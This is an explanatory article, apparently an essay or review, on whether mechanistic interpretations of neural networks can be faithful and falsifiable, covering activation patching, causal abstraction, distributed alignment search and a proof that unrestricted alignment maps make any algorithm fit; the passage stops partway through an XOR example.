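# Can mechanistic explanations of neural networks be faithful and falsifiable without assuming how features are encoded?

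## What a mechanistic explanation claims, and what would refute it

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of a neural network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand. Researchers often compare it to reverse-engineering a program from its complete machine code without the programmer's notes.

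Neural networks need mechanistic explanations because nobody writes down a plan for how they work. Engineers choose a network's size and training procedure, but training sets the numbers that determine what the network does. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) observe that researchers know these numbers exactly, can repeat any experiment perfectly and can alter any part of the network, but typically still cannot say how it does its task.

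Researchers have tried to look inside neural networks for decades. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the foundations of the modern field to work on image-recognition networks, particularly the "Circuits" programme that Olah and colleagues set out in 2020, which later researchers extended to language models. As the field has grown, so has the demand that its explanations meet ordinary scientific standards, above all that an experiment could refute a wrong explanation. This is difficult because an experiment on a network's internal variables starts from a guess about how the network stores them.

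### Layers, activations and features

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers and returns another, which becomes the next layer's input. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) writes the first layer's result for an input x as h₁ = f₀(x), and each later layer's result as hₗ₊₁ = fₗ(hₗ). The last layer turns its list into probabilities over possible outputs. For a language model, those outputs are the candidates for the next word or word fragment.

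The activation, which some authors call the hidden state, is the list h of neuron values at one layer for one input. An activation with two entries is a point on a plane, and one with thousands of entries is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally and may use in its computation, such as a picture containing a curve or a sentence being in Italian. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features, which makes features harder to find than if each had its own neuron. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists posited to explain what they could observe. Researchers can measure a network's activations directly, but features are part of a theory about those activations.

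### The three parts of a mechanistic claim

A mechanistic claim specifies an algorithm and where each of its variables is located in the network, and it predicts how changing the network at those locations will affect the output.

Sutter and colleagues treat the algorithm as a small causal model with input nodes, output nodes and inner nodes between them. A fixed rule computes each node's value from the nodes that feed into it. Because the rules are explicit, a researcher can also hold an inner node at the value it would have had for a different input, then run the remaining steps to see what the algorithm would output.

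A good example comes from Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2025), and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) uses it as a benchmark. The researchers asked the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They proposed that the model uses a two-step algorithm, going from the city to its state and then from the state to its capital, with the state as the inner variable. They located this variable in a "Texas" feature that became active before the model produced "Austin". If this explanation was right, suppressing that feature and putting one for California in its place should make the model answer "Sacramento", and it did.

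If the model had memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin, and the Texas feature was only a by-product, the swap would have left the answer at "Austin". Šekrst and Geld caution that the features belonged to a second network, which the researchers had trained to imitate the original in more readable parts, so the location is only as reliable as the imitation. However, the changed answer came from the original model, and a badly misleading imitation would tend to predict effects that don't appear in the original.

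Dropping any of the three parts makes the claim much weaker. Without locations, "the model finds the state first" means only that the model gives the same answers as a two-step procedure would, and a lookup table could give those answers too. A claim that makes no prediction only labels a part of the model.

### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers change networks in two main ways. The first, ablation, removes a component's contribution, usually by setting its activations to zero or to their average over many inputs. If zeroing one layer's output stops a language model from completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", that layer mattered to the answer.

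It is less clear what the layer mattered for. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note that the model's activations on this prompt hold many facts together: the sentence is in English, the landmark is the Colosseum, and the statement concerns a location. Ablation can do damage by disrupting any of these. Activation patching is more selective because it replaces an activation with its value on another input. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while replacing one activation with its saved counterpart, and checks whether the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". The other input determines which fact is tested. Patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro", for example, keeps the landmark but changes the language.

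A component can carry the relevant information even if patching it changes nothing. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to these techniques for non-experts, says that such a result means the information was elsewhere, but Heimersheim and Nanda describe a case where that conclusion would be wrong. Suppose that either of two components, A or B, is enough to produce the right answer. Overwriting A alone has no effect because B still produces the answer, and overwriting B alone has no effect because A does. Real networks sometimes behave this way. When researchers disable certain components that copy a name into the output, backup components start doing the same work, and in one set of measurements this compensated for about 70 per cent of the lost effect.

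*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causal relevance from causal role. An intervention can show that a component affects the answer and still leave open several accounts of what the component does. To choose between them, a researcher needs an intervention for which the accounts predict different outcomes. The Dallas experiment was designed this way. It tested for a particular new answer, while a cruder test would have checked only whether the original answer was disrupted.

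### Faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it describes the computation that the network performs. The standard reference is Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, which credits the term to Harrington and colleagues (1985). The paper distinguishes faithful explanations, which accurately reflect the model's reasoning, from plausible ones, which convince people. The difference matters most when someone acts on the explanation. For example, a judge may be worse off with a plausible but unfaithful explanation of why a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend than with no explanation.

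Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because anyone who could would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Nor does an explanation's usefulness show that it is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights would accompany the correct answers, even though none of the highlights would show what the model relied on.

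Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the explanation and the network give the same outputs. Explanatory faithfulness requires that the explanation's intermediate values closely match the network's activations, layer by layer. Mechanistic explanations are meant to have explanatory faithfulness, but checking for it requires a translation between the two, because the explanation's intermediate value may be "Texas" while the network's is a list of numbers.

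Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will be perfectly faithful. An explanation simpler than the network leaves something out, so it will go wrong on some input. They therefore ask for a graded standard, under which an explanation can be faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs. This is sensible, but it means that a single failed prediction no longer refutes an explanation, and researchers have to decide in advance how many failures they will accept.

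### Falsifiability

A claim is falsifiable if it rules out some result that an experiment could produce. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) complained that the field had too few such claims. Researchers had produced striking pictures of what neurons respond to and which parts of an image matter, but they hadn't turned the resulting intuitions into hypotheses that an experiment could refute.

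Leavitt and Morcos took one idea and restated it in forms that were increasingly easy to refute. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" (DNN stands for deep neural network) is compatible with any result because "foundation" is undefined. The prediction that such neurons exist could fail, but finding them would show little about whether the network needs them. A better version predicts that ablating them will lower the network's accuracy. The strongest version predicts that removing neurons selective for curves will hurt performance on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. It also includes a rival hypothesis that the network relies more on patterns spread across neurons, in which case removing such a pattern should do more damage than removing single neurons. The strongest version is therefore partly a hypothesis about how the network encodes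 features.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, restate the standard as three requirements. Claims must be falsifiable, meaning that a targeted test could prove them wrong. They must be reproducible, meaning that the same mechanism appears across runs and persists when the inputs change. They must also predict what will happen under new conditions.

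Their main example shows why falsifiability alone is not enough. A model translates English into Spanish, and one of its neurons causes it to choose the masculine article "el". In the toy training data, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. The neuron might stand for "doctor", which would mean that the model is biased, or for "male", which would not. Every sentence in that data fits both readings. Only a sentence about a female doctor or a man with another job can tell them apart. Lee and colleagues say that causal and mechanistic methods come closer to Leavitt and Morcos's standard than earlier work did. But they find that none of the four families of methods they grade, such as attention maps and probes (small classifiers that read a property from activations), meets all three requirements.

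### How the two properties come apart

Whether an explanation is falsifiable depends on what it claims, but whether it is faithful also depends on the network. An explanation can therefore be falsifiable and false. In 2017, Radford and colleagues found a single neuron in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative in tone. Ablating this "sentiment neuron" tests the claim that the network needed it to detect sentiment. Leavitt and Morcos report that when Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) ablated the neuron, the network's ability to detect sentiment barely changed. This result refutes the claim, but it does not show that the neuron was unused, because other neurons may have carried the same information.

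Saliency maps failed in the opposite way. They are heat maps that mark the parts of an image on which a network's decision supposedly rests, such as the ears in a picture of a cat. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced the parameters of trained networks with random ones and made the maps again. Many of the methods produced nearly the same maps as before, and these often resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which involves no trained network. A map that looks the same whatever the network has learned is not evidence about what it has learned, so such a map gives no reason to believe that a network relies on the ears, even if it does.

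The position paper *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) applies this lesson by asking how likely a method would be to reveal that the hypothesised mechanism was absent, if it were. Researchers can find out by trying the method on systems whose design they know. At a minimum, their predictions for a trained network should differ from those for an untrained one. High scores alone do not answer this question. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) objects that researchers often report such scores in support of causal claims without stating the assumptions those claims depend on.

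### Three assumptions about encoding

Patching a variable requires one of those assumptions. To replace "the city" in an activation and leave everything else unchanged, a researcher must decide which aspect of the activation encodes the city. Hu and colleagues urge researchers to treat such choices as hypotheses in their own right. Sutter and colleagues list three positions on how networks encode information, which a layer with two neurons can illustrate. Suppose the layer encodes two features of the prompts above, the city c (0 for Paris, 1 for Rome) and the language l (0 for English, 1 for Italian).

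Under the privileged bases hypothesis, individual neurons are the natural units of storage. The activation is (c, l), so an English prompt about Rome gives (1, 0). The researcher swaps the city by copying the first neuron's value from one run into another.

**Linear subspaces.** The linear representation hypothesis places features in directions (or in flat subspaces with several dimensions) that need not line up with neurons. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Elhage and colleagues popularised the name in machine learning in 2022. Rotating the previous code by 45 degrees changes the activation to ((c − l)/√2, (c + l)/√2). Each neuron now responds to both features, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that such a rotation keeps the two feature directions at right angles and loses no information. The city can still be recovered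 as the sum of the two neurons divided by √2, but copying one neuron no longer transfers it correctly. If a researcher copies the first neuron from the English Rome prompt into the English Paris prompt, the result is about (0.71, 0), which decodes to a city of 0.5 and a language of −0.5. The city has moved only halfway to Rome, and the language has changed too. If the researcher instead undoes the rotation, swaps the city value, and rotates again, only the city changes.

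The non-linear representation hypothesis allows features to take any shape. For example, the distance from the origin could encode the city, 1 for Paris and 2 for Rome, while the angle encodes the language, with English, Italian, French and German a quarter turn apart. The four Rome points then surround the four Paris points, so no straight line separates the cities. The quantity h₁² + h₂² does separate them, because it is 1 for Paris and 4 for Rome. Changing Paris to Rome means doubling the distance and keeping the angle, which moves the English point to the right and the Italian point upwards, so no single direction represents the city. The hypothesis also permits shapes far more complicated than these rings.

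Each position includes the one before it as a special case, because a single neuron is one particular direction and a straight direction is one particular shape. Each position therefore allows more ways of translating activations into an algorithm's variables than the one before it. Researchers call such a translation an alignment map.

Suppose a researcher claims that a network carries out a certain algorithm, and the claim is false. To test it, the researcher translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables, swaps one variable's value between two inputs, and compares the network's output with the algorithm's. If the outputs differ, the algorithm may be wrong, or the translation may be. A researcher who assumes nothing about how features are encoded can always try another translation, so it is unclear whether any result would show the explanation to be false.

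## Matching an algorithm to a network through an alignment map

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a translation between a network and an algorithm succeeds. It treats the two as causal models of the same process, with the algorithm giving less detail, and the translation succeeds if interventions on the network and the algorithm have matching effects. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) present the theory as a common language for mechanistic interpretability and describe ablation, activation patching and many other methods as special cases.

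### Two causal graphs

Much of this work uses a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects. The answer is "same" if the objects match within both pairs or within neither, and "different" if they match within only one. For example, a triangle and a square followed by a circle and a star get "same", because neither pair matches. Two triangles followed by a square and a circle get "different". Psychologists use versions of the task to test whether infants and animals can reason about relations between relations.

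An obvious algorithm checks whether the values in each pair are equal, then compares the two results. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) represents it as a causal graph with seven nodes. The inputs A₁, A₂, A₃ and A₄ each hold 0 or 1. B₁ is 1 if A₁ = A₂ and 0 otherwise, and B₂ is defined the same way for A₃ and A₄. The output C is 1 ("same") if B₁ = B₂ and 0 ("different") otherwise. If a researcher fixes B₂ at a chosen value, A₃ and A₄ no longer affect it.

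A neural network is also a causal graph. Its nodes are neurons, and the network's weights specify the arithmetic rule for computing each neuron's value. Overwriting a neuron's value is an intervention on that node.

Two maps connect the graphs. The first, τ, translates a state of the network, meaning the values of all its neurons, into a state of the algorithm. The second, ω, translates an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. If L is the network (the low-level model) and H is the algorithm (the high-level one), then H abstracts L when, for every permitted intervention i,

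τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Run(Lᵢ) is the state the network reaches under intervention i. On the left-hand side, the researcher intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right-hand side, the researcher translates the intervention and then runs the algorithm under it. Both must give the same state. Setting the input counts as an intervention, so the condition requires the network's and the algorithm's outputs to agree, and it also covers what would happen if the inner variables had other values.

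### A network built to match

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate the condition with a small network whose weights they chose by hand. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output. The first hidden layer computes

H₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), H₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), H₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), H₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃),

where ReLU replaces a negative number with zero. With inputs of 0 and 1, H₁ and H₂ are both 0 if the first pair matches, and one of them is 1 if it doesn't. Their sum d₁ is therefore 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, and the sum d₂ of H₃ and H₄ does the same for the second pair. The second hidden layer computes ReLU(d₁ − d₂), ReLU(d₂ − d₁), d₁ and d₂, and the output is

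y = ReLU(|d₁ − d₂| − 0.99d₁ − 0.99d₂).

The map τ sets B₁ to 1 if H₁ = H₂, B₂ to 1 if H₃ = H₄, and C to 1 if y is zero or less. It drops the neurons in the second hidden layer, groups H₁ with H₂ and H₃ with H₄, and merges each pair's states (1, 0) and (0, 1) into the value "mismatch". Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that these three operations are enough to build any map that gives each variable its own neurons.

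Researchers test the map with activation patching, which this literature calls an interchange intervention. They run the network on a base input but replace some of its activations with the values the network computes on a source input. If the map is correct, replacing H₁ and H₂ should have the same effect as replacing B₁ in the algorithm.

| Run | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | y | Network | Algorithm |
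|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source (1,0,0,0) | (1,0,0,0) | (1,0,1,0) | 0.01 | different | different |
| Base (0,0,0,0) | (0,0,0,0) | (0,0,0,0) | 0 | same | same |
| Base (0,0,0,0) after the swap | (1,0,0,0) | (1,0,1,0) | 0.01 | different | different |
| Base (0,0,1,0) | (0,0,1,0) | (0,1,0,1) | 0.01 | different | different |
| Base (0,0,1,0) after the swap | (1,0,1,0) | (0,0,1,1) | 0 | same | same |

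With the base (0,0,0,0), the swap changes the answer from "same" to "different". The algorithm predicts this change, since B₁ becomes 0 while B₂ stays at 1, so C becomes 0. This is a weak test because the swapped run has the same activations as the source and would give the source's answer anyway. The base (0,0,1,0) is a better test. This base and the source each give "different" on their own, but the swapped run gives "same", as the algorithm predicts, because both pairs are now mismatched.

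The second base also shows why the two weights of 0.99 must be negative. If they were +0.99, two mismatched pairs would give y = 1.98 and the wrong answer, "different". The output formula in the original, larger version of this network by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues likewise subtracts both terms. The weights must also be smaller than 1 in size, since otherwise a single mismatched pair would give y = 0 and the answer "same".

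Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. With 16 possible inputs, there are 256 combinations of base and source for the B₁ swap. The network gives the predicted output on all of them, so its IIA is 100 per cent. With +0.99, it would fail on the 64 combinations that put two mismatched pairs together, and its IIA would be 75 per cent.

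### Which interventions count

The equation must hold for every permitted intervention, but researchers permit only a small fraction of the possible interventions. They usually set neurons only to values that some real input produces. Neurons hold real numbers, so nobody could test every possible value, and most have no clear translation into the algorithm's terms.

In the hand-built network, the map works for every state that the network reaches by itself but fails for one that it never reaches. On inputs of 0 and 1, the neurons H₁ and H₂ are never both 1. Suppose a researcher sets both to 1 while the second pair matches. Because H₁ = H₂, this state counts as a match under the map, so the algorithm's answer is "same". But d₁ is now 2, so y = 2 − 1.98 = 0.02 and the network's answer is "different".

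Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues therefore build the translation from the inputs. They run each input through both models, pair the neurons' values with the algorithm's value, and leave the translation undefined for neuron values that no input produces. Their version of the network takes three shapes as objects, which gives 81 possible inputs, and they provide code that checks the permitted interventions, including the 81³ (531,441) that replace both inner variables at once. This kind of procedure can still fail if two inputs produce the same neuron values but need different values in the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues call the resulting relation "input-restricted" abstraction and note that practitioners typically use it. It is weaker than the full condition because a network could satisfy it and still depart from the algorithm when something pushes its activations outside their normal range.

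### Constructive and distributed abstraction

The hand-built example is a constructive abstraction, in which each of the algorithm's variables has its own group of neurons and no two groups overlap. Training rarely produces this arrangement. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows that a test can easily reject a correct algorithm if it assumes neurons are grouped this way.

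Geiger, Wu and colleagues describe a toy network that computes "p and q". It rotates the two inputs by 20 degrees to get the values of two hidden neurons, adds these values, and outputs "true" if the sum exceeds 1.8. Its output is correct for all four inputs. Suppose a researcher matches the first neuron to p and the second to q, takes "p false, q true" as the base, and copies in the first neuron's value from the source "p true, q true". In the algorithm, p and q are now both true, so the output is "true". In the network, the neurons hold 0.60 from the source and 0.94 from the base. Their sum is 1.54, so the output is "false". If the researcher instead undoes the rotation, replaces the first coordinate with the source's, and rotates back, the neurons hold 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, and the network outputs "true". Geiger, Wu and colleagues call the negative result spurious because it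 comes only from the arbitrary choice of neurons as units.

Distributed abstraction allows for this by adding a step. An invertible function φ, the alignment map, first rewrites a layer's activation h as an equally long list of new coordinates. Separate groups of these coordinates then stand for separate variables. An interchange intervention becomes

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base), with the variable's coordinates taken from φ(h_source)).

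Not every coordinate has to belong to a variable. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the unassigned coordinates as a place for activity that doesn't affect the behaviour under study. Because φ is invertible, applying φ and then φ⁻¹ without a swap returns exactly the original activation, so the map alone cannot alter an ordinary run. Invertibility doesn't limit the map's effect in this way after a swap, when φ⁻¹ receives a mixture of two activations that may not correspond to any real input.

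Geiger, Harding and Icard use the same two steps to define what it means for a system to implement an algorithm relative to a class of permitted maps. Until someone chooses that class, there is no definite answer to whether a network implements an algorithm.

### Distributed alignment search

For a trained network, nobody knows φ in advance. Earlier methods tried out groups of neurons one after another. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, learns the map by gradient descent, the same method of small repeated corrections that trains the network itself. It works as follows:

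1. Choose an algorithm, a layer of the network, and the number of coordinates that each variable will occupy.
2. Pick a base input at random, and a source input for each variable in the swap.
3. Run the algorithm on the base with those variables set to their source values. Its output, y, is the target.
4. Run the network on the base up to the chosen layer, apply φ, copy in the coordinates from the sources, apply φ⁻¹ and let the network finish.
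5. Compute the loss, −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability that the network now gives to the target. The loss is zero if the network is certain of the target and grows as p(y) falls.
6. Adjust φ to reduce the average loss over many such examples, and repeat. The network and the algorithm stay as they are.
7. On new pairs that played no part in training, count how often the network's most probable output is the target. This share is the IIA.

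The training targets come from the algorithm under test, so training optimizes the map to support the hypothesis. Looking for the best map is reasonable when a researcher wants to know whether a good translation exists, but the resulting score measures the network and the fitted map together.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied DAS to a network that they had trained on hierarchical equality, with 16 neurons in each layer. They tested three algorithms that all solve the task. One computes both equalities, one computes only the left equality before the final step, and one stores the identity of the first object. The algorithms give the same outputs on an ordinary run, but interventions can distinguish between them. In the first layer, with eight coordinates per variable, the algorithm with both equalities reached an IIA of 100 per cent, while the one that stores the first object reached 52 per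 cent, which is about chance. A search over groups of neurons, without the rotation, reached at most 60 per cent for the algorithm with both equalities. With DAS, the IIA for that algorithm fell to 57 per cent in the second layer and 50 per cent in the third, which suggests that the two equalities are available as separate linear variables only early in the network.

These figures are the best of three training runs, and they come from the pairs used to train the map. They show how well a rotation could fit those pairs but don't measure how well it would do on new ones. Sutter and colleagues later tested linear maps on held-out pairs and saw a similar drop in the third layer.

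The algorithm with only the left equality reached 90 per cent IIA in the first layer. A map that correctly locates both equalities should also work for the left one alone, so the lower score probably means training missed the best map. A low IIA can therefore result from a failed search even when a suitable map exists.

### Three kinds of alignment map

Sutter and colleagues compare three kinds of map, which correspond to the three assumptions about encoding.

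Under the identity map, φ(h) = h, the coordinates are the neurons themselves. The map doesn't have to be learned, but the researcher must still decide which neurons belong to which variable. Sutter and colleagues add neurons to each group one at a time, choosing those that reduce the loss most. Using this map assumes the privileged bases hypothesis. A perfect match under it would be a constructive abstraction.

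An orthogonal map, φ(h) = Wh, multiplies the activation h by a matrix W that preserves lengths and angles. It rotates the space and may also reflect it. Geiger, Wu and colleagues used such maps, which assume the linear representation hypothesis and also that different variables occupy directions at right angles. If a layer of two neurons stored the city and the language in directions 60 degrees apart, both features would be linear, but no orthogonal map could give each its own coordinate. An orthogonal matrix has 120 free parameters to fit for a layer of 16 neurons and almost 295,000 for a layer of 768.

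For non-linear maps, Sutter and colleagues use a reversible residual network, or RevNet. Each layer of a RevNet splits its input into two halves, a and b, and computes

a′ = a + F(b), b′ = b + G(a′),

where F and G are small neural networks. To reverse the layer, one subtracts G(a′) from b′ to recover b, and then F(b) from a′ to recover a. This works whatever F and G compute, so the map can bend the space in complicated ways and remain invertible. More layers, or wider ones, allow more complicated maps. A RevNet carries the non-linear representation hypothesis.

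A small circuit from Geiger, Harding and Icard shows that a non-linear map can match an algorithm to a network when a rotation can't. The circuit solves hierarchical equality with two inner units. D₁ records whether the first pair matches, and D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs and passes it to the output. Neither unit stores B₂, the algorithm's variable for whether the second pair matches. A non-linear map can recover B₂ by keeping D₁ and replacing D₂ with 1 if D₁ = D₂ and 0 otherwise. This map is invertible, and swapping either of its coordinates between inputs and then translating back changes the output as the algorithm predicts.

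No rotation could isolate B₂ here, because the second pair matches when (D₁, D₂) is (0, 0) or (1, 1). These are opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates them from the other two. The non-linear map succeeds by computing an equality itself. Geiger, Harding and Icard ask whether anyone would want to say that this circuit implements the algorithm that checks the two pairs separately. An analyst who permits only linear maps must say no, while one who permits every invertible map must say yes.

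### How researchers read the score

Before DAS begins, the researcher chooses the algorithm, the layer, the number of coordinates per variable, the family of maps and the inputs to sample from. Training then fits one map from that family. Later variants learn more than the map. For example, Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many coordinates each variable needs, which avoids a manual search but gives the method another way to find a match.

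*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) takes a perfect IIA for every variable to mean that all possible interventions have the same effect on the network and the algorithm. In practice, researchers test a sample of interventions and compare only the final outputs, although the original equation concerned the whole state. Sutter and colleagues note that DAS mostly ignores how the inner variables get their values. DAS users treat a low-loss map as sufficient evidence that the algorithm abstracts the network.

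A second experiment by Geiger, Wu and colleagues shows that a perfect score can leave open what a layer represents. They trained the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi", for example, implies that he is talking to someone in a car. They then tested an algorithm with an inner variable for whether the first word implies the second, and found a map in the ninth layer with an IIA of 100 per cent. But when they trained a second rotation inside the coordinates they had found, part of that space stored the identity of one word, with an IIA of 97 to 98 per cent. They concluded that what looked like a representation of the relation between the words was a data structure holding the two words. The same check on the equality network gave only 51 per cent, which supports the view that its first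 layer does represent whether the objects match.

A low score is also hard to interpret. The algorithm may be wrong, the variable may be in another layer or need more coordinates, the family of maps may be too narrow, or the training may have failed. A high score shows that at least one map in the family makes the sampled swaps come out as the algorithm predicts. This is strong evidence for the algorithm only if no map in the family could do the same for a network that works differently. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak conditions, a family containing every invertible map does not meet this condition.

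## Why an unrestricted map lets every algorithm fit

Sutter and colleagues prove that a researcher who may use any invertible alignment map can match a network to every algorithm that solves the same task. The match is input-restricted, as it usually is in practice. After every permitted swap, the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. Every such algorithm therefore gets an IIA of 100 per cent, whether or not the network actually runs it.

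The algorithm must still give the right answers on ordinary runs, so the theorem doesn't let anyone interpret a network that checks equality as a chess program. It undermines claims about the steps between input and output, which are what a mechanistic explanation adds to a description of behaviour. Philosophers have long made a similar complaint that, under a loose enough mapping, almost any physical system carries out almost any computation.

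### The five assumptions

Sutter and colleagues assume the following:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends.
2. No layer loses information about the input. Two different inputs always produce different activations, a property that mathematicians call injectivity.
3. Every output is reachable from every layer. For each possible answer, some setting of the layer's neurons makes the rest of the network give that answer.
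4. The algorithm's order of steps fits the network's. Each variable can have a neuron to itself, variables that the algorithm computes earlier can sit in earlier layers, and every layer has at least one neuron left over.
5. The network solves the task, with the right answer on every input.

Language models have countably many possible inputs, because a prompt is a finite string of tokens from a finite vocabulary. Digital images are also countable, because their pixels take a limited number of values. The assumption that inputs are countable fails in theory for a network that accepts any real number, including the hierarchical equality network in Sutter and colleagues' own experiments, although a computer can represent only finitely many of those inputs.

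The order of steps is rarely a problem when an algorithm has two or three variables and the network has many layers with hundreds of neurons each, but it would rule out an algorithm with more successive steps than the network has layers. The requirement that the network solve the task without error is stricter, and few language models meet it on realistic inputs. A researcher can get around this by studying only the inputs that the network gets right.

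The assumption that every output is reachable is less certain. A language model has to score tens of thousands of tokens using an activation with far fewer numbers, so some tokens may never get the top score, whatever the activation. Sutter and colleagues cite Grivas and colleagues (2022), who found that such tokens can exist in theory but rarely do in practice. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) supports the assumption for earlier layers. In many language models, each block rescales its input to a fixed length, computes a result and adds it to the original activation. The rescaling limits the result's size, however large the activation is, and the paper proves that the sum can therefore take any value. So if some activation in the last layer produces an answer, some activation in every earlier layer does too.

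### Whether networks lose information about their inputs

Sutter and colleagues prove that when a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, has random weights, every layer almost surely keeps all inputs distinct and so keeps all the information about the input. This holds even though many of the network's operations, such as ReLU, merge different values. Two inputs could collide only if some weight took exactly one particular value, and a weight drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of doing so.

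That proof covers untrained transformers, but researchers usually want to explain trained ones. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) extend the result to trained transformers in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. They treat the distance between two prompts' activations as a function of the model's weights. If the model is built from sufficiently smooth functions, this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with zero volume. One can choose weights by hand that give the two prompts different activations, which rules out the first case. A step of gradient descent cannot map a region of weights with positive volume into a set with zero volume, so training doesn't make the two prompts' activations identical either.

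Their proof is about the last layer's activation at the final token of the prompt. It also covers earlier layers, because two prompts with identical activations in one layer would have identical activations in every later layer.

Experiments are consistent with the proof. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two identical in any model or layer they tested. They also recovered the exact text of 100 prompts from the activations of GPT-2 Small. At each position, their method tries possible tokens until one reproduces the recorded activation. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), GPT-2 meets all the conditions of the proof. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the result, with the same caveats, to a model's output probabilities.

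These proofs treat activations as real numbers with unlimited precision. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports that tests on LLaMA-3 and Qwen models found no collisions at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but some at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. The results also concern only activations that prompts produce. If an algorithm has variables in several layers, Sutter and colleagues' construction also needs patched activations to stay distinct from one layer to the next, and Nikolaou and colleagues' proof doesn't directly cover patched activations.

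These gaps probably don't make the unrestricted test reliable. If a few inputs collide or a few tokens are unreachable, a false algorithm will fail on the swaps that involve them but can still pass on all the others.

### How the proof works

Sutter and colleagues construct the map φ one layer at a time. The activations that can occur in a layer before anyone swaps anything there are countable, while the real numbers are not, so φ can ensure that no two of these activations share a value in any coordinate. Knowing one coordinate is then enough to recover the whole activation, and from it the input and the value of each of the algorithm's variables.

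Suppose a researcher copies a variable's coordinate from a source run into a base run. The copied coordinate has the source's serial number and the others have the base's. No ordinary run produces such a mixture, so φ⁻¹ can send it anywhere. The mixture identifies both runs, which is enough to work out what the algorithm would output after the swap. Sutter and colleagues define φ⁻¹ to send the mixture to an activation from which the rest of the network gives that output.

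Such an activation exists because every output is reachable. There are uncountably many, since a small enough change to an activation doesn't change the network's top answer. Each mixture can therefore have its own activation, which keeps φ invertible. The leftover neuron's coordinate always keeps the base's serial number, so the information about the base survives even if the researcher swaps every variable in the layer. Sutter and colleagues then extend φ to the rest of the activation space and repeat the procedure in the next layer.

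The network has to solve the task itself, because the map only affects runs with a swap and cannot correct a wrong answer in a run without one.

The map in this construction contains most of the algorithm. Choosing where to send each mixture requires knowing in advance what the algorithm would answer and how the later layers respond to any activation. The later layers only need to be able to produce each answer. Sutter and colleagues therefore call the construction a form of extreme overfitting.

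With a linear map, the researcher cannot choose a convenient activation for each mixture of coordinates. Almost any rotation would still give countably many activations different values in every coordinate, so each coordinate could identify the activation it came from. But the same rotation also determines which activation each mixture becomes when the researcher rotates back, and the network may well respond to that activation with an output that the algorithm did not predict.

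The construction is also an idealisation. On a real computer, a 32-bit coordinate has only about 4.3 billion possible values, too few to give every possible prompt its own serial number. Each serial number would have to span several coordinates. This is a mild restriction, because researchers typically give a variable many coordinates anyway.

### Two algorithms for XOR

A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show the construction at work. The task is XOR, for which the answer is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. Consider two algorithms, each with a single inner variable v:

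- The copying algorithm sets v = x₁ and then computes y = v XOR x₂.
- The conjunction algorithm sets v = x₁ AND x₂ and then computes y = (x₁ OR x₂) AND NOT v.

Both algorithms are correct on all four inputs, but they can give different outputs after a swap. If we take v from the source (1,1) and put it into the base (1,0), v is 1 in both algorithms. The copying algorithm then computes 1 XOR 0 and outputs 1, while the conjunction algorithm computes (1 OR 0) AND NOT 1 and outputs 0.

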